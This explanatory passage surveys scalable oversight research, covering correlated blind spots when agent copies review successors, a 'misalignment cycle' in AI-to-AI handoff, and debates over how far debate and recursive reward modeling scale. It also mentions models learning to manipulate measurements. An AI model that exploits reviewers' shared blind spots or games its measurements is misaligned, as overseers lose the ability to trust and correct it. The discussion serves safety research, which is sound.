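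Combining evidence is a separate problem. Suppose ten copies of an agent each review its successor, and each has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. All ten would miss it about once in ten million cases if their mistakes were independent, but 20% of the time if they shared a blind spot. The copies have the same weights and training, so the real figure may be much closer to 20%. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but here developers might discover the error only after deploying a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that recursive reward modeling or debate can solve this problem in their current form, because neither has a good way to combine evidence whose errors are correlated.

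A chain of small steps can pass on both trust and flaws. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a "misalignment cycle" that could begin when companies hand AI development over to AI agents. Each generation is more capable than the agents that built it and inherits their flaws. People look at only a small part of the work, usually after other AI agents have reviewed it.

The whole chain therefore depends on its first link. The forum post *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* describes a "chicken-and-egg" problem in which people call a system safe because its assistant was safe, but nobody has yet shown how to build a safe assistant. The post suggests a more modest use for AI help on tasks that people believe they can judge. Developers would deploy a system only if people working alone and people with AI assistance both judged it safe, so the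 assistance could block a deployment but could not justify one by itself.

### How far up should the chain go?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects AI-assisted oversight to help people supervise systems somewhat smarter than themselves, but doubts that debate, amplification and similar methods will work for arbitrarily powerful ones. Greenblatt thinks researchers should design these methods for systems whose general ability is roughly human or somewhat above, even if they are far better than people in some narrow fields. Better oversight of such systems could help people control them, get more safety research out of them, or prepare for a time when people defer to them completely.

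Leike has likewise written that there was never good reason to expect amplification, debate or recursive reward modeling to scale indefinitely. He expected them to contribute much to aligning automated researchers of roughly human ability, alongside other methods such as interpretability and adversarial testing. But if those automated researchers then have to make their successors safe, the plan still relies on a chain like the one Bowkis and colleagues criticize.

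One person who replied to Greenblatt agreed that using weaker AIs to help oversee stronger ones probably won't scale without limit, but was more hopeful about getting a strong model to reveal its own knowledge. That could work for systems well beyond human ability, because the overseer can draw on more knowledge as the agent becomes more capable. The discussion also included some hope for new forms of debate, in which the critic likewise improves along with the agent it criticizes, though existing versions would still need substantial new ideas.

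*Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* recommends training AI systems only for tasks that people feel able to judge. A reply below it objects that this doesn't stop developers from building more capable models. If developers can train those models only on results they can measure, the models will keep getting better at predicting and manipulating the measurements. The reply concludes that people who want to avoid this danger should try to stop developers from building such capable systems, because declining to train the systems for complex work would leave the capability in place for anyone to use.
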